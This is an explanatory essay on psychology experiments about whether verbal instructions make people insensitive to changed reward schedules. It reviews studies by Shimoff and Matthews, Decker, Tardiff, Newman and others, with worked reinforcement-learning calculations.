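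Their advice to the Army also assumes that consequences can regain control. They recommended that training expose soldiers as much as possible to the natural results of their actions when the Army wanted them to adapt, and eliminate those results as far as possible when it wanted soldiers to resist them. Eliminating the results would be pointless if instruction alone took behavior out of the control of its consequences.

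Haas illustrates the difference between following a rule and learning from experience with two people who play draw poker, one by hunches acquired over many games and the other by a book of odds. Then someone removes some cards from the deck. If the 8s are gone, a player who holds 6, 7, 9 and 10 and draws one card has no chance of getting the 8 she needs, compared with about 9% from a full deck. The player who relies on hunches may adjust while the other keeps consulting the book. But Haas expects the second player might eventually look for a new book or stop following this one, so the two may differ only in how soon they adjust. Galizio (1979) thought that rules work like other signals, which people follow when doing so is reinforced and ignore when it isn't.

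If instruction only delays adjustment, the length of the delay still needs an explanation. The student who finally slows down may have noticed that her earnings have changed, decided that the instruction is out of date, or stopped caring whether the experimenter minds. In each case, until then she either had not detected the change or had some other reason to persist, so step 3 of the argument was false.

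## Do instructed people learn from the new outcomes but not act on them?

A student who keeps pressing fast after the schedule changes may not have learned what earns points now, or she may have learned it and carried on anyway. Her pressing looks the same in both cases, so researchers have looked for other evidence of learning by asking people how the task works and by fitting mathematical models of learning to their choices. People sometimes know the schedule without acting on it. In some models a misleading instruction distorts learning, and in others it distorts only choice, but outcomes still have some influence on behavior in both.

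### Knowing the schedule and pressing as before

Shimoff and Matthews gave seven students the same two buttons as in the previous experiment, with a random-ratio 20 schedule on the left and a random-interval 20-second schedule on the right. Every ten minutes the lights above the buttons went out, and the students had two minutes to write down what they thought earned points on each button. The experimenters had shaped the pressing of three students and instructed the other four. In some sessions they also took away a point for every fiftieth press.

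Shimoff and Matthews report that accurate guesses generally came before appropriate pressing, which here means pressing faster on the left button. Their descriptions of the seven students are more mixed:

- Two students, one shaped and one instructed, wrote something accurate about the difference between the buttons a session before they pressed at different speeds.
- One began to guess accurately and to press differently at about the same time, soon after presses started to cost points.
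- One pressed differently while presses cost points, but first wrote an accurate guess in a later session.
- One did both from the first session.
- Two never pressed differently: the one who wrote about irrelevant things, and another who wrote about how many presses each point took.

The third and fourth of these cases also provide the evidence that people can know a schedule and ignore it. Both instructed students came to press the two buttons at similar speeds, although their written guesses were still accurate. The student who had done everything right from the first session stopped pressing the buttons at different speeds in the third session, started again when presses lost points, and stopped again when they no longer did.

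The payoffs make this less surprising. The right button earns about 3 points a minute at 120 presses a minute and nearly as many at 30, so even a student who understands this has no reason to slow down except to save effort. The charge for pressing takes away 2.4 of the 3 points at 120 presses a minute, but only 0.6 at 30, which leaves the student with more than 2. On the left button, each press still gains an average of 0.03 points after the charge, so pressing fast remains worthwhile. The student who had guessed accurately from the start pressed the two buttons at different speeds even in the first two sessions, before there was a charge. From the third session on, she did so only when it affected her earnings.

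Shimoff and Matthews conclude that describing a contingency and responding to it are separate behaviors that need not correspond. That seems right, but their experiment doesn't show that instructions cause the mismatch. One of the students whose guesses fit the contingency better than their pressing did had learned by shaping. A stronger test would penalize people for ignoring what they had learned, and would measure learning by something other than a written answer.

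### A false hint

Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009), in *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, used a task in which people earn fewer rewards if they ignore experience. Participants chose between symbols that had different probabilities of reward. The experimenters falsely told them that one symbol was the most likely, or the least likely, to be rewarded. Participants' choices followed this hint even though their experience contradicted it.

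A later version of the task for children is easier to picture. Decker, Lourenco and colleagues (2015), in *Experiential reward learning outweighs instruction prior to adulthood*, asked 87 people aged 6 to 34 to help a hungry mouse find cheese behind one of two colored mouseholes. There were three pairs of holes, and each pair appeared 60 times:

| Pair | Better hole | Worse hole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, cheese 80% of the time | B, 20% |
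| 2 | C, 70% | D, 30% |
| 3 | E, 70% | F, 30% |

Participants first read on the screen that hole F "has a good chance of containing cheese". They then took a short quiz that asked them to recall which hole the hint had recommended. After 180 choices with feedback, they took a test without feedback that paired every hole with every other.

D and F are equally bad, so any preference between them must come from the hint. If someone chooses A over D five times out of six in the test but A over F only three times out of six, the difference measures how much the hint has raised their preference for F. Decker and colleagues averaged this comparison with a similar one involving B to give each person a bias score.

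During feedback, participants of all ages first followed the hint and gradually moved to E, the better hole. In the test, adults still treated F as considerably better than D, while children and adolescents showed much less bias. Better learning in general does not explain this difference, since the children did worse than the adults on the two pairs without a hint.

Decker and colleagues put the effect in the 2009 experiments at 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations, which is large. Other kinds of information can have similar effects. *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* (Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill, 2018) cites experiments in which descriptions of a partner's moral character changed how much people shared, although a computer played all the partners identically.

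### Two ways for a hint to work

To explain these results, researchers start from a standard model of learning by trial and error. It gives each option a value, *Q*, which is the learner's current estimate of how often the option pays. After each choice, the estimate moves part of the way toward the outcome:

new *Q* = *Q* + α · (*r* − *Q*)

Here *r* is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The prediction error is *r* − *Q*, the difference between the outcome and the estimate. If *Q* is 0.5 and α is 0.2, a reward raises the estimate to 0.6 and no reward lowers it to 0.4.

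A second equation turns estimates into choices. The probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is

P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (*Q*₁ − *Q*₂)))

where β is how consistently the learner picks the option with the higher estimate. With β = 5 and a lead of 0.2, option 1 gets chosen 73% of the time.

A hint could change either equation. Doll and colleagues described the two possibilities as different brain circuits. Both involve the striatum, a deep brain structure important for learning from rewards, and the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead involved in following rules. In one circuit, the prefrontal cortex distorts learning in the striatum, which ends up with a false value for the recommended option. In the other, the striatum learns the true value, but the instruction overrides it when the person chooses.

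**Biased learning.** The learner gives extra weight to rewards from the recommended option and less weight to its failures. With a bias *b* greater than 1, the first equation becomes, for that option only:

- after a reward: new *Q* = *Q* + α · *b* · (1 − *Q*)
- after no reward: new *Q* = *Q* + (α / *b*) · (0 − *Q*)

**Biased choice.** The learner's estimates follow the ordinary equation, but the recommended option gets a bonus, ρ, whenever she chooses. Tardiff and colleagues wrote this version of the override idea, in which ρ lies between 0 and 1:

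P(recommended) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (*Q* of recommended + ρ − *Q* of other)))

Setting *b* to 1 or ρ to 0 gives back the standard model.

### Five trials with a bad option

Suppose a learner tries a recommended option five times and is rewarded only on the third try. She starts with no opinion of the option (*Q* = 0.5), and her learning rate is 0.2. In the biased case, *b* is 2, which doubles that rate to 0.4 for rewards and halves it to 0.1 for failures.

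| Try | Outcome | Estimate, ordinary learning | Estimate, biased learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | No reward | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 2 | No reward | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 3 | Reward | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 4 | No reward | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 5 | No reward | 0.29 | 0.52 |

After four failures and one reward, the biased learner rates the option slightly higher than she did at the start, because the reward raised her estimate more than the four failures together lowered it.

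More experience doesn't necessarily correct her. If the option pays with probability *p* and she keeps choosing it, her estimate stops drifting when the average pull from rewards, *p* · α · *b* · (1 − *Q*), equals the average pull from failures, (1 − *p*) · (α / *b*) · *Q*. Solving for *Q* gives

*Q* = *p* · *b*² / (*p* · *b*² + 1 − *p*)

The estimated value of an option that pays 30% of the time therefore settles at about 0.63 when *b* is 2. An unbiased estimate of the 70% alternative settles at 0.70, so this learner comes to prefer the better option, but only narrowly. If *b* is above about 2.3, she keeps preferring the worse option however long she plays.

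A learner whose bias is in choosing can behave the same way. Her estimate falls to 0.29, as in the ordinary column, but if her bonus is 0.23, she treats the option as though it were worth 0.52, just as the biased learner does. Faced with an untried alternative valued at 0.5, both would choose the recommended option about 53% of the time.

Both accounts also fit the adults in Decker and colleagues' experiment. Hole F is worth about 0.63 to a learner with biased learning and *b* at 2, and 0.60 to one with biased choice and a bonus of 0.3. Both values are below E (0.70) but far above D (0.30), so either learner would move from F to E during training and still choose F over D in the test. An experimenter might separate the accounts by announcing afterward that the hint was false. A learner with biased choice could then immediately use an accurate estimate, which a learner with biased learning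 would not have.

Another possibility is that the hint only raises the learner's starting estimate of the option. *Developmental Changes in Learning*, a review, uses ice cream as an example. If a friend praises a flavor, your estimate might begin at 0.8 before you taste it. But ordinary learning quickly removes the effect of a higher starting estimate. A learner who began at 0.8 and had the five outcomes in the table would end at 0.39, against 0.29 for one who began at 0.5, and the gap would keep shrinking by a fifth with each try. After twenty tries it would be almost gone, so a higher starting estimate cannot explain a bias that lasts for dozens of outcomes.

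### Which model fits better?

The best-fitting model in *Instructional control of reinforcement learning* (2009) was one of biased learning. It amplified outcomes that agreed with the instruction and diminished those that contradicted it, which the paper calls a "confirmation bias".

The result depends on which alternatives the model was compared with. The main alternative that placed the bias in choice rather than learning was a Bayesian model, in which the learner tracks both her estimate of an option's reward rate and how certain she is of it. She abandons the recommended option only once she is confident that it is rewarded less than half the time. Suppose she switches only when her estimate is at least two standard deviations below 0.5, and she begins by thinking every reward rate equally likely. After one reward in five tries, her estimate is 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.16.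 Two standard deviations above 0.29 is 0.61, so she stays. After nine rewards in thirty tries, her estimate is 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.08. Two standard deviations above 0.31 is 0.47, so she switches.

This is a sensible way to treat advice, but it describes people's choices poorly. According to Tardiff and colleagues, it had not explained behavior during training better overall than the standard model, which ignores the hint. It also compares the recommended option with an even chance instead of with the alternative on offer, so it is unsuitable for the test phase. Outperforming it is therefore weak evidence that the bias is in learning.

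Tardiff and colleagues built the fixed-bonus model to give the choice account a better chance. They ran a similar task with 126 people, told them that one poor symbol had "the best chance of being correct", and analyzed the 103 who learned well enough on the pairs without a hint. Each person made 240 choices with feedback and 90 without. When fitted to both phases, the fixed-bonus model did better than the standard, biased-learning and Bayesian models.

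The scoring method penalizes a model for each adjustable number. The biased-learning model had separate biases for rewards and failures, so it needed two more numbers than the standard model, while the fixed-bonus model needed only one more. The penalty is reasonable because extra numbers make any model easier to fit, but it means that a narrow loss for the biased-learning model would not prove that people learn without bias.

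The 2018 comparison deserves more weight because it included both the 2009 winner and a stronger rival. It doesn't settle the question, because the two models make nearly identical predictions over much of the task, as the worked example shows, and some people may be biased in learning while others are biased in choosing.

### What brain studies add

Brain imaging could in principle distinguish the accounts, because a hint should change the striatum's response to a reward or a failure if it distorts learning, but not if it only overrides choice.

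*How instructed knowledge modulates the neural systems of reward learning* (Li, Delgado and Phelps, 2010) found that telling people the reward probabilities weakened the response to feedback in brain regions involved in reward learning. Tardiff and colleagues read this and similar work as consistent with the prefrontal cortex influencing prediction errors in the striatum. Li and colleagues' result doesn't necessarily show that instructions distort learning, because their instructions were accurate. Someone who already knows that a cue is rewarded 75% of the time has little to learn from any single outcome, so it is reasonable for them to give feedback less attention. It remains unclear whether people treat feedback the same way when the instruction is false.

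Different parts of the brain may also treat instructions differently. *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* (2016) examined how people learn which cues predict something unpleasant. Responses in the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes, changed when people received new instructions. Responses in the amygdala, which is important for learning about threats, followed experience instead. If the same is true of rewards, some parts of the brain may learn the true outcomes while others follow the instructions. The study has weaker evidence about where the influence of instructions comes from. Part of the prefrontal cortex responded more in instructed people, but only at a statistical threshold that was not corrected for the number of places the researchers had looked.

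Tardiff and colleagues tried to change the bias by passing a weak electric current through the scalp over the prefrontal cortex. Current in the direction they expected to strengthen prefrontal control made people follow the false hint more, but only early in training. Current in the opposite direction, which they tentatively expected to reduce the bias, had no effect. They also replicated an earlier finding that people with a particular variant of a gene affecting prefrontal dopamine followed false hints more, although a hundred or so people is a small sample for a genetic association. Even if both results are sound, they only indicate that the prefrontal cortex contributes, and a stronger prefrontal influence could either distort learning or override choice.

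In *Characterizing the mechanisms of instructed reinforcement learning with fMRI pattern-similarity analysis*, Prentis, Tardiff and Thompson-Schill describe the existing proposals as conflicting. In some, the prefrontal cortex biases the brain's learning signals, in others it weakens them, and in others it overrides them.

### Distorted consequences and lost control

In both models, outcomes continue to affect what people do. A learner with biased learning responds more strongly to rewards from the recommended option than an ordinary learner would. A learner with biased choice learns which option is better, and switches to it when its lead exceeds her bonus. Consequences stop controlling behavior only at the extremes, for example if *b* is so large that failures don't count at all. Decker and colleagues' participants were not at that extreme, because they gradually gave up the false hint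 while they were getting feedback. For this kind of task, the claim that instruction removes behavior from the control of its consequences is too strong.

The two models apply less directly to the schedule experiments. The hints were false from the start, whereas an instruction in the standard experiment becomes false when the schedule changes. After some of those changes, the old way of pressing also earns nothing. Biased learning can keep a bad option attractive indefinitely only if that option is sometimes rewarded, because the bias works by amplifying rewards.

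Suppose a learner values fast pressing at 0.9 when the points stop, again with a learning rate of 0.2. With ordinary learning, her estimate falls below 0.1 after 10 unrewarded tries. That takes 21 tries if *b* is 2, and 109 if *b* is 10, the highest value Tardiff and colleagues' version allows. If she is used to earning a point for every 18 presses, she might count each run of 18 as one try. At two presses a second, 109 runs take about 16 minutes. The people in Kaufman, Baron and Kopp's 1966 experiment pressed without reinforcement for as long as two or three hours, so biased learning of this strength would not be enough to explain their persistence. A bias in choice could keep them pressing that long if the bonus for obeying exceeded whatever they thought they could gain by doing something else.

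Participants in the schedule experiments may not have known what they could gain by responding differently. Decker and colleagues' participants saw hole E beside hole F every time and could try it whenever they liked. A student told to press fast sees no such alternative, so she may learn accurately that fast pressing no longer earns points but have no estimate of what slow pressing would earn.

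## Do instructed people notice that the schedule has changed?

Often they have no way to notice. Someone who keeps pressing at the instructed speed may never produce the consequences that distinguish the new schedule from the old one. Or she may produce them occasionally without recognizing them, because her points already arrived irregularly. Under both explanations, she still cares about the points and should adjust once the change becomes plain. Lack of contact with the new consequences explains persistence well when the instructed way of pressing earns as many points as before, but neither explanation works well when it stops earning points altogether.

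### Too slow to find out

Shimoff and Matthews credit Galizio with the idea that instructions prevent contact with the changed schedule. In 1979, Galizio suggested that instructed people often press too fast to experience the consequences of pressing slowly. On an interval schedule, a longer pause makes the next press more likely to earn a point, but a person who presses three times a second never pauses long enough to benefit. To find out whether this was the whole explanation, Shimoff and Matthews needed instructed people who pressed slowly.

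In their first experiment, 21 students pressed a telegraph key for points worth a cent each. Ten of them read "You must press slowly; pressing too rapidly will not work" and watched the experimenter press the key two or three times, about 3 seconds apart. The experimenters shaped the other eleven students' pressing. A random-interval schedule made a point available every 15 seconds on average, and only a press after a 3-second pause could collect it. Ten minutes into a later session, usually the third, the experimenters dropped the pause requirement without signaling the change.

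In the second experiment, with 14 students, each press that met a 4-second requirement had a one-in-four chance of earning a point. Halfway through a session, usually the second, the requirement fell to 1 second.

| Change | Shaped students who sped up | Instructed students who sped up | Most that speeding up could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-second requirement removed | 6 of 11 | 4 of 10 | About 0.5 points a minute |
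| 4-second requirement cut to 1 second | 4 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 11.25 points a minute |

The count of six leaves out a shaped student who sped up only briefly and who, seen through the one-way window, seemed to be asleep for part of some sessions. One of the four instructed students in the first row did not speed up until the next session.

The gains in the last column come from the schedules. In the first experiment, a student who pressed every 5 seconds earned about 3.4 points a minute. Pressing every second would have raised that only to about 3.9, because the interval schedule limited earnings. Over the remaining 40 minutes, the difference would have been worth about 19 cents.

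In the second experiment, a student who kept pressing every 4 seconds still earned 3.75 points a minute, but she could have earned 15. This cost her about $2.80 over the last 25 minutes of the session, and about $5.60 more if she came back and pressed at the same pace for another 50 minutes.

Shimoff and Matthews designed the second experiment to make consequences more likely to override the instruction, but about the same proportion of instructed students sped up in both experiments. The groups are too small to show that the money made no difference. Still, we would expect this result if most of the instructed students never learned that they could earn more.

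### Did the instructed students meet the change?

Shimoff and Matthews, by contrast, wrote that in most cases instructed pressing remained insensitive "despite contact with the contingencies", so lack of contact could not be the whole explanation.

Their second experiment doesn't establish this. The cut from 4 seconds to 1 affected only presses made between 1 and 4 seconds after the previous one. These presses had earned nothing before the change, and now they had the same one-in-four chance of a point as slower presses, whose chance stayed the same. A student who never pressed in that range therefore never encountered the change, however many points she earned, and Shimoff and Matthews don't report how many such presses the instructed students made.

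Small differences in steadiness could decide who made contact. Suppose an instructed student presses about every 4 seconds, which is 375 times in the 25 minutes after the change, and that an occasional press comes early. The chance that at least one early press earns her a point depends on how often she slips:

- **One press in 500 is early:** 17%
- **One press in 100 is early:** 61%
- **One press in 20 is early:** 99%

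This may partly explain why students with the same instructions behaved differently. It could also explain why the three instructed students who did speed up took longer to do so than the shaped ones.

Even when an early press earns a point, an instructed student learns less from it than a shaped one does. The shaped student probably discovered the pause by pressing too soon and earning nothing, so the point contradicts her experience. A student who pressed slowly from the beginning may never have had such failures. If a press after 3 seconds earns her a point, she can conclude that pressing after 3 seconds never counted as pressing "too rapidly".

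Shimoff and Matthews themselves use lack of contact to explain why three shaped students in their first experiment didn't speed up after the requirement was removed. These students pressed so slowly that a typical session had only one or two presses less than 3 seconds apart. Six instructed students in that experiment didn't speed up either, and some of them may have pressed just as steadily.

Some students may still have been insensitive to the new schedule despite contact with it, such as any who earned points for several early presses and then went back to the instructed pace. But students who never departed from that pace had no contact with the change. Shimoff and Matthews's low-rate experiments are therefore weak evidence that instructions reduce the effect of consequences people have encountered.

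A rule can also keep people away from part of a schedule that comes around repeatedly. In the 1986 light-and-matrix experiment by Hayes, Brownstein, Zettle, Rosenfarb and Korn, anyone who stuck to a single instructed speed could do well in only one half of the schedule. Hayes, Dixon and colleagues (1997), in *Deviations from Animal Standards in Human Schedule Performances Through Self-Generated Verbal Behavior*, summarize the result: people's behavior often matched a specific instruction whether or not it was accurate. (The Hayes of 1997 is Linda Hayes, and the Hayes of 1986 is Steven Hayes.)

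The 1997 experiment had a similar result. Three students wrote down what they thought earned points, and each student's notes went to three other students as instructions. All nine recipients followed the notes. The three who received accurate notes pressed appropriately. The other six received wholly or partly inaccurate notes and mostly reproduced the note-writer's mistakes.

### Students who were looking for the answer

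If instructions cause insensitivity by narrowing what people do, instructions that encourage people to try different things should not cause it. Shimoff and Matthews tested this with the three students whose task was to work out how to earn the most points. In the second session, the requirement alternated between 4 seconds and 1 second every 12 minutes.

| 12-minute period | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
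|---|---|---|---|
| First, 4 seconds | 177 presses, 16 points | 174 presses, 22 points | 126 presses, 17 points |
| Second, 1 second | 314 presses, 32 points | 225 presses, 43 points | 293 presses, 50 points |
| Third, 4 seconds | 349 presses, 17 points | 128 presses, 26 points | 197 presses, 21 points |
| Fourth, 1 second | 220 presses, 39 points | 255 presses, 56 points | 338 presses, 79 points |

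Students 2 and 3 pressed faster whenever the requirement was shorter. Student 1 did so at first, but then pressed fastest when the requirement was back at 4 seconds and slowed down when it fell.

The points also give a rough idea of how the students made contact with the new schedule. About a quarter of qualifying presses earned a point, so student 3, who earned 17 points in the first period, probably met the requirement on about 68 of 126 presses. The other 58 or so came too early. These early presses lost the student points at the time, but they meant that the student was already pressing early when such presses began to earn points.

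None of the three students found the best speed. A perfectly timed student would have earned about 180 points in each 1-second period, and the highest score was 79. Sensitivity here means moving in the right direction, which is much easier than earning every available point.

The instructions in the second experiment had also told students to earn as many points as they could, so the important difference seems to be that the problem-solvers had to find the right speed for themselves. But their instructions also made it clear that the experimenters wanted them to explore, so students trying to please the experimenters might have behaved the same way. Shimoff and Matthews add that such instructions may work only for the feature they draw attention to. Asking people to press at the most efficient speed, for example, might make them sensitive to changes in the required speed but not in the required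 force.

### Practice at several speeds

People who have practiced several ways of responding should also be more likely to encounter a new schedule's contingencies. In 1990, Joyce and Chase pointed out that following a rule can reduce variability when a person needs it to make that contact. A 1988 experiment by LeFrancois, Chase and Joyce, which Baumann, Abreu-Rodrigues and Souza (2009) describe in *Rules and Self-Rules*, had already provided some evidence that varied practice helps. One group of students worked on several schedules and received an accurate description of each, while other students worked on only one schedule. Everyone then moved to a fixed-interval schedule with no description. The students with varied training slowed down, which saves effort on an interval schedule, while the others kept pressing as before.

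The varied group had received several descriptions, worked on several schedules and pressed at several speeds, and any of these might have helped. Baumann and colleagues tried to separate these factors. Their students pressed keys to move a colored square down a pyramid and earned a point for every eight moves. Some students practiced on three types of schedule, including a fixed-time schedule that moved the square after a set time whatever they did. Others practiced only on fixed-ratio schedules, which favor fast pressing. In each group, some students chose a description of the schedule from a list, some received a description that another student had chosen, and some received none.

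The test was a fixed-interval schedule that allowed one move every 15 seconds. A student who presses five times a second makes 75 presses for each move and 600 for each point, though 8 well-timed presses would be enough. Both ways of pressing earn points at the same rate, so a student who keeps pressing fast loses only effort.

All eight students who had both varied schedules and descriptions slowed down. Most of the others slowed less or not at all, and students who had only one type of schedule and a description of it were especially persistent. Without descriptions, varied practice was no better than practice on one type of schedule. The pattern was similar in a second experiment, in which students wrote their own descriptions (one described a fixed-time schedule as "Just waiting") or received ones that other students had written.

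In the third experiment, students practiced on three different schedules that all rewarded fast pressing, and they pressed at similar speeds throughout. Some had accurate descriptions of all three schedules. In the test, the students slowed less than the groups in the earlier experiments that had both varied practice and descriptions. Descriptions therefore seem to help people adapt when people also practice at different speeds.

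These experiments had only four students in each group. They also made the change obvious, since the square turned orange and a message told students to discover the best way to move it, so they are poor tests of whether people notice an unannounced change but reasonable tests of what people do once they know about one. A student who has only ever pressed fast may know that the schedule is new and still not think of pressing slowly.

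Torgrud, Holborn and Zak tested that possibility more directly in a 2006 experiment that Baumann and colleagues describe. Two groups practiced at a variety of speeds, but only one group's practice included speeds close to the one that was efficient in the later test. That group was more likely to press efficiently in the test. If varied practice mainly taught people that conditions change, both groups should have done well. Baumann and colleagues don't dismiss this idea, because their own students with varied practice and no descriptions had no advantage.

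### Points that come and go anyway

A student can also encounter the new consequences without noticing that they are new. If every press normally earns a point, a single press that earns nothing shows that something has changed, but if only some presses earn points, students expect runs without any. The table shows how many presses in a row must earn nothing before a run that long would happen by chance less than one time in 20.

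| Chance that a press earns a point | Unrewarded presses in a row |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 |
| 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 40 | 119 |

Instructions are also most useful on irregular schedules. Baumann and colleagues cite Cerutti's (1991) *Discriminative Versus Reinforcing Properties of Schedules as Determinants of Schedule Insensitivity* for the finding that rules help people learn the appropriate behavior when contingencies are imprecise. The same irregularity may make it hard to tell when a rule is out of date.

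In *The Effects of Magnitude and Schedule of Reinforcement on Instruction-Following*, Newman (1996) tested how much the regularity of rewards matters. He had 18 students take pegs from the left or right side of a Battleship board. Before each turn, they received an instruction to use one side. They could earn tokens, which were tickets in a $100 lottery. Students learned at the start that the instructions would vary in accuracy and that doing the opposite would sometimes be the best way to earn tokens.

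The experiment had five phases. For half of the students, the proportion of accurate instructions went from 100% to 50% to 0% and back up. For the other half, it started and ended at 0% and reached 100% in the middle. When it was 0%, students earned tokens only by disobeying. The right choice earned a token every time, every second time or every third time, depending on the student. Newman gave more turns to students whose choices earned tokens less often, so everyone could earn 150 tokens.

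The six students whose right choices earned tokens every time learned to follow all of the instructions when they were accurate and to disobey all of them when they were not. The other twelve did not adjust to the accuracy of the instructions. Five never disobeyed in 300 or 450 turns, and three more disobeyed fewer than ten times. A student who always obeyed earned only about 90 of the 150 tokens in one order of phases and about 60 in the other.

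When disobedience is reinforced only every third time, a student who tries it once or twice in a 0% phase gets nothing and may go back to obeying. When it is reinforced every time, a single try shows the student that it works. In interviews afterward, students on the schedules with less frequent reinforcement said they had tried to form hypotheses but could not work out which strategy was best. Newman concluded that the crucial difference was how easily students could tell the schedules apart.

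Social pressure alone can't explain the difference between the groups, because in all of them the experimenter sat across the table and the instructions had the same wording.

Newman also followed one person through the change. Don, a teenager with autism, earned tokens by turning on a red or a green light and received an instruction before each choice. When red always earned two tokens and green one, whatever the instruction, he gradually learned to ignore the instructions and choose red. Newman then gave one token for every fifth red choice and every tenth green choice. Red still earned twice as much, and Don could exchange his tokens only if he earned the maximum in a block of trials, but he followed all 300 instructions in this phase. After Newman went back to rewarding every choice, Don was earning all the available tokens by the third block.

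#### Time and signals

It also takes time to learn an irregular schedule. The patterns that researchers expect from animals come largely from Ferster and Skinner, whose book drew on about 70,000 recorded hours of pigeons' responses. Linda Hayes and colleagues gave three rats and 15 students the same short exposure to a series of schedules. In each session, each part of the schedule came up five times and ended after three rewards, so each part gave 15 rewards. Neither the rats nor the students showed the textbook patterns. Hayes and colleagues cite a suggestion by Torgrud and Holborn (1990) that longer exposure may bring human behavior under the schedule's control. A person who has not adjusted after half an hour may need longer, as a rat would.

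A signal should make a schedule change easier to notice. Baumann and colleagues cite a 1992 finding by Hanna, Blackman and Todorov that response rates tend to stay the same after a schedule changes unless the accompanying signals change too. They use this finding to explain why their results differed from those of Rosenfarb and colleagues, who had also studied rules that students made up or received. In the Rosenfarb experiment, students with rules took longer to stop pressing in extinction than students without them, but nothing signaled that extinction had begun.

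Signals aren't always enough, however. In Shimoff and Matthews's two-button task, lights showed which schedule was in force, but most students still pressed both buttons at similar speeds. Researchers can also make the difference in reinforcement more obvious. In *Toward a Procedure to Study Rule-Governed Choice*, a red or blue circle indicated which of two rules to follow, and following one rule was reinforced about six times as often as following the other. If people follow the less reinforced rule in a task like this, it is hard to argue that they can't tell the two situations apart.

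### When the rule already explains the points

Otto, Torgrud and Holborn proposed in 1999 that instructed insensitivity is a case of blocking, which researchers had already found in animals. A rat that has learned that a noise predicts a shock learns little about a light that later comes on with the noise, because the light adds no new information. In the same way, a student who has read that slow pressing earns points may learn little about the schedule from earning them.

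The learning model from the false-hint experiments can represent this if the learner compares each outcome with the combined value of all the cues present. Every cue's value then changes by

α · (*r* − sum of the cues' values)

where α is the learning rate and *r* the outcome, as before. Suppose α is 0.2 and two cues are present when a student presses the key, the instruction and the length of her pause. For simplicity, every slow press earns a point.

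- **Without an instruction,** the pause is the only cue. Its value rises from 0 to 0.67 after five points, and eventually approaches 1.
- **With an instruction she already trusts,** the instruction starts with a value of 0.9, so the first point is only 0.1 better than expected. The two cues share the small adjustments that follow. After five points, the pause has a value of about 0.05, and it never gets much higher.

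The instructed student has earned as many points as the other student, but she has learned almost nothing about what produces them. When the schedule changes, she has no knowledge of the old schedule to compare with the new one.

Unlike the other two explanations, blocking can explain why a student fails to learn the new schedule even when she makes contact with it and it is easy to read. It also predicts that an instruction will interfere less if she receives it after learning the schedule for herself, and that learning will restart as soon as the points no longer match what the instruction led her to expect. In Shimoff and Matthews's second experiment, a student who kept to the old pace saw nothing unexpected, so blocking predicts persistence there, just as lack of contact does. In extinction, every unrewarded press is unexpected, so she should begin to learn from the first few.

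### When the old way stops paying

None of these explanations easily accounts for persistence in extinction. A student who has been earning a point for one press in 20 needs about 59 unrewarded presses to be fairly sure that something has changed. That takes half a minute at two presses a second, but some people in Kaufman, Baron and Kopp's experiment kept pressing for hours.

Newman's obedient students also had reason to suspect that the instructions were wrong. During the 0% phases, obeying earned them nothing for 60 or 90 turns, and they already knew that the instructions could be wrong. Lack of contact explains why they never found out that disobeying would have earned them something, but not why they never tried it. The irregular schedule can't explain that either, because it could mislead only students who had disobeyed at least once.

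The contact explanation has a general limitation: it describes how persistence continues once a person has settled into one way of responding, but not why she doesn't try another after the first one fails. An uninstructed person adapts to the same new schedule sooner, on average. She might have had more practice at varying her responses while learning the task, which would be a difference in contact. She might also feel freer to experiment.

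Some students in Shimoff and Matthews's guessing experiment described the two buttons correctly but still pressed them at similar speeds, which a failure to notice also cannot explain.

Newman's last experiment is the clearest sign that something else is involved. He repeated the peg task but gave some students white or black cards instead of verbal instructions. *The effects of schedules of reinforcement on instruction-following in human subjects* (Newman, Hemmes and Buffington, 1995) describes an experiment with the same comparison. In Newman's experiment, everyone adjusted when the right choice was reinforced every time. When it was reinforced only every second or third time, the students with cards adjusted better than those with verbal instructions. The schedules were equally hard to work out in both groups, and disobeying was just as easy, so the words must have had an influence that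 the cards did not.

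## Is persistence the result of past rewards for following rules?

Newman's students had years of experience following other people's instructions, usually with good results, but no such experience with white and black cards. This suggests another explanation for persistence, that people learn to follow instructions because doing so is usually rewarded, and they bring the habit into the laboratory. On this view, a student who keeps pressing fast after the points stop is responding to the consequences of following instructions in the past, not to the current ones.

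Several experiments support part of this explanation by showing that people follow instructions more or less readily depending on how they have been rewarded for doing so. But the explanation relies mainly on a lifetime of rewards that no researcher has observed.

### Rule-following as a learned class

Skinner held that people tend to follow a rule because following similar rules has paid off before. He treated rule-following as a class of behavior, a set of responses that have the same kind of consequence and become more or less frequent together. A rat gets food whether it presses the lever with its left paw or its right, so both presses belong to one class. Putting on a coat, washing hands and waiting for a green light look nothing alike, but a child whose parents approve of all three may learn them as a single class, "doing what Mom and Dad say". Such a class can take in new responses,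 so a student told for the first time to "press this key slowly" does it even though no one has ever rewarded her for pressing that key.

Martínez Sánchez, Ortiz Rueda and González Zepeda credit Baron and Galizio (1983), among others, with the view that how strongly an instruction controls behavior depends both on a person's experience with that instruction and on past reinforcement for following instructions in general. These can conflict, as when someone who has usually been rewarded for following instructions follows "press fast" and earns nothing.

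Cerutti's discrimination theory of 1989 explains how past rewards can lead a person to follow an instruction she has never been given before. People first learn simple discriminations, such as what to do on hearing "open", "door" or "when the bell rings". An instruction combines them, so a person can respond correctly to "when you hear the bell ring, open the door" without ever having done it. Because she learned the parts through rewards in other situations, her behavior can be well established before she has been rewarded in the new one.

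Podlesnik and Chase (2006), in *Sensitivity and Strength*, describe two sources of rewards for following instructions. Parents, siblings and teachers reward people for doing so, and many instructions also work, as when someone follows directions to a station and gets there. The first source overlaps with pliance, but a habit that other people have rewarded can continue when nobody is watching.

A long history of rewards for following rules could also explain why instructed behavior persists in extinction, which lack of contact with the change in reinforcement could not. Many useful instructions bring no visible reward for years. A driver may fasten her seat belt 10,000 times and never need it. Someone who has learned to follow instructions through long periods without reward has less reason to stop after ten minutes without points.

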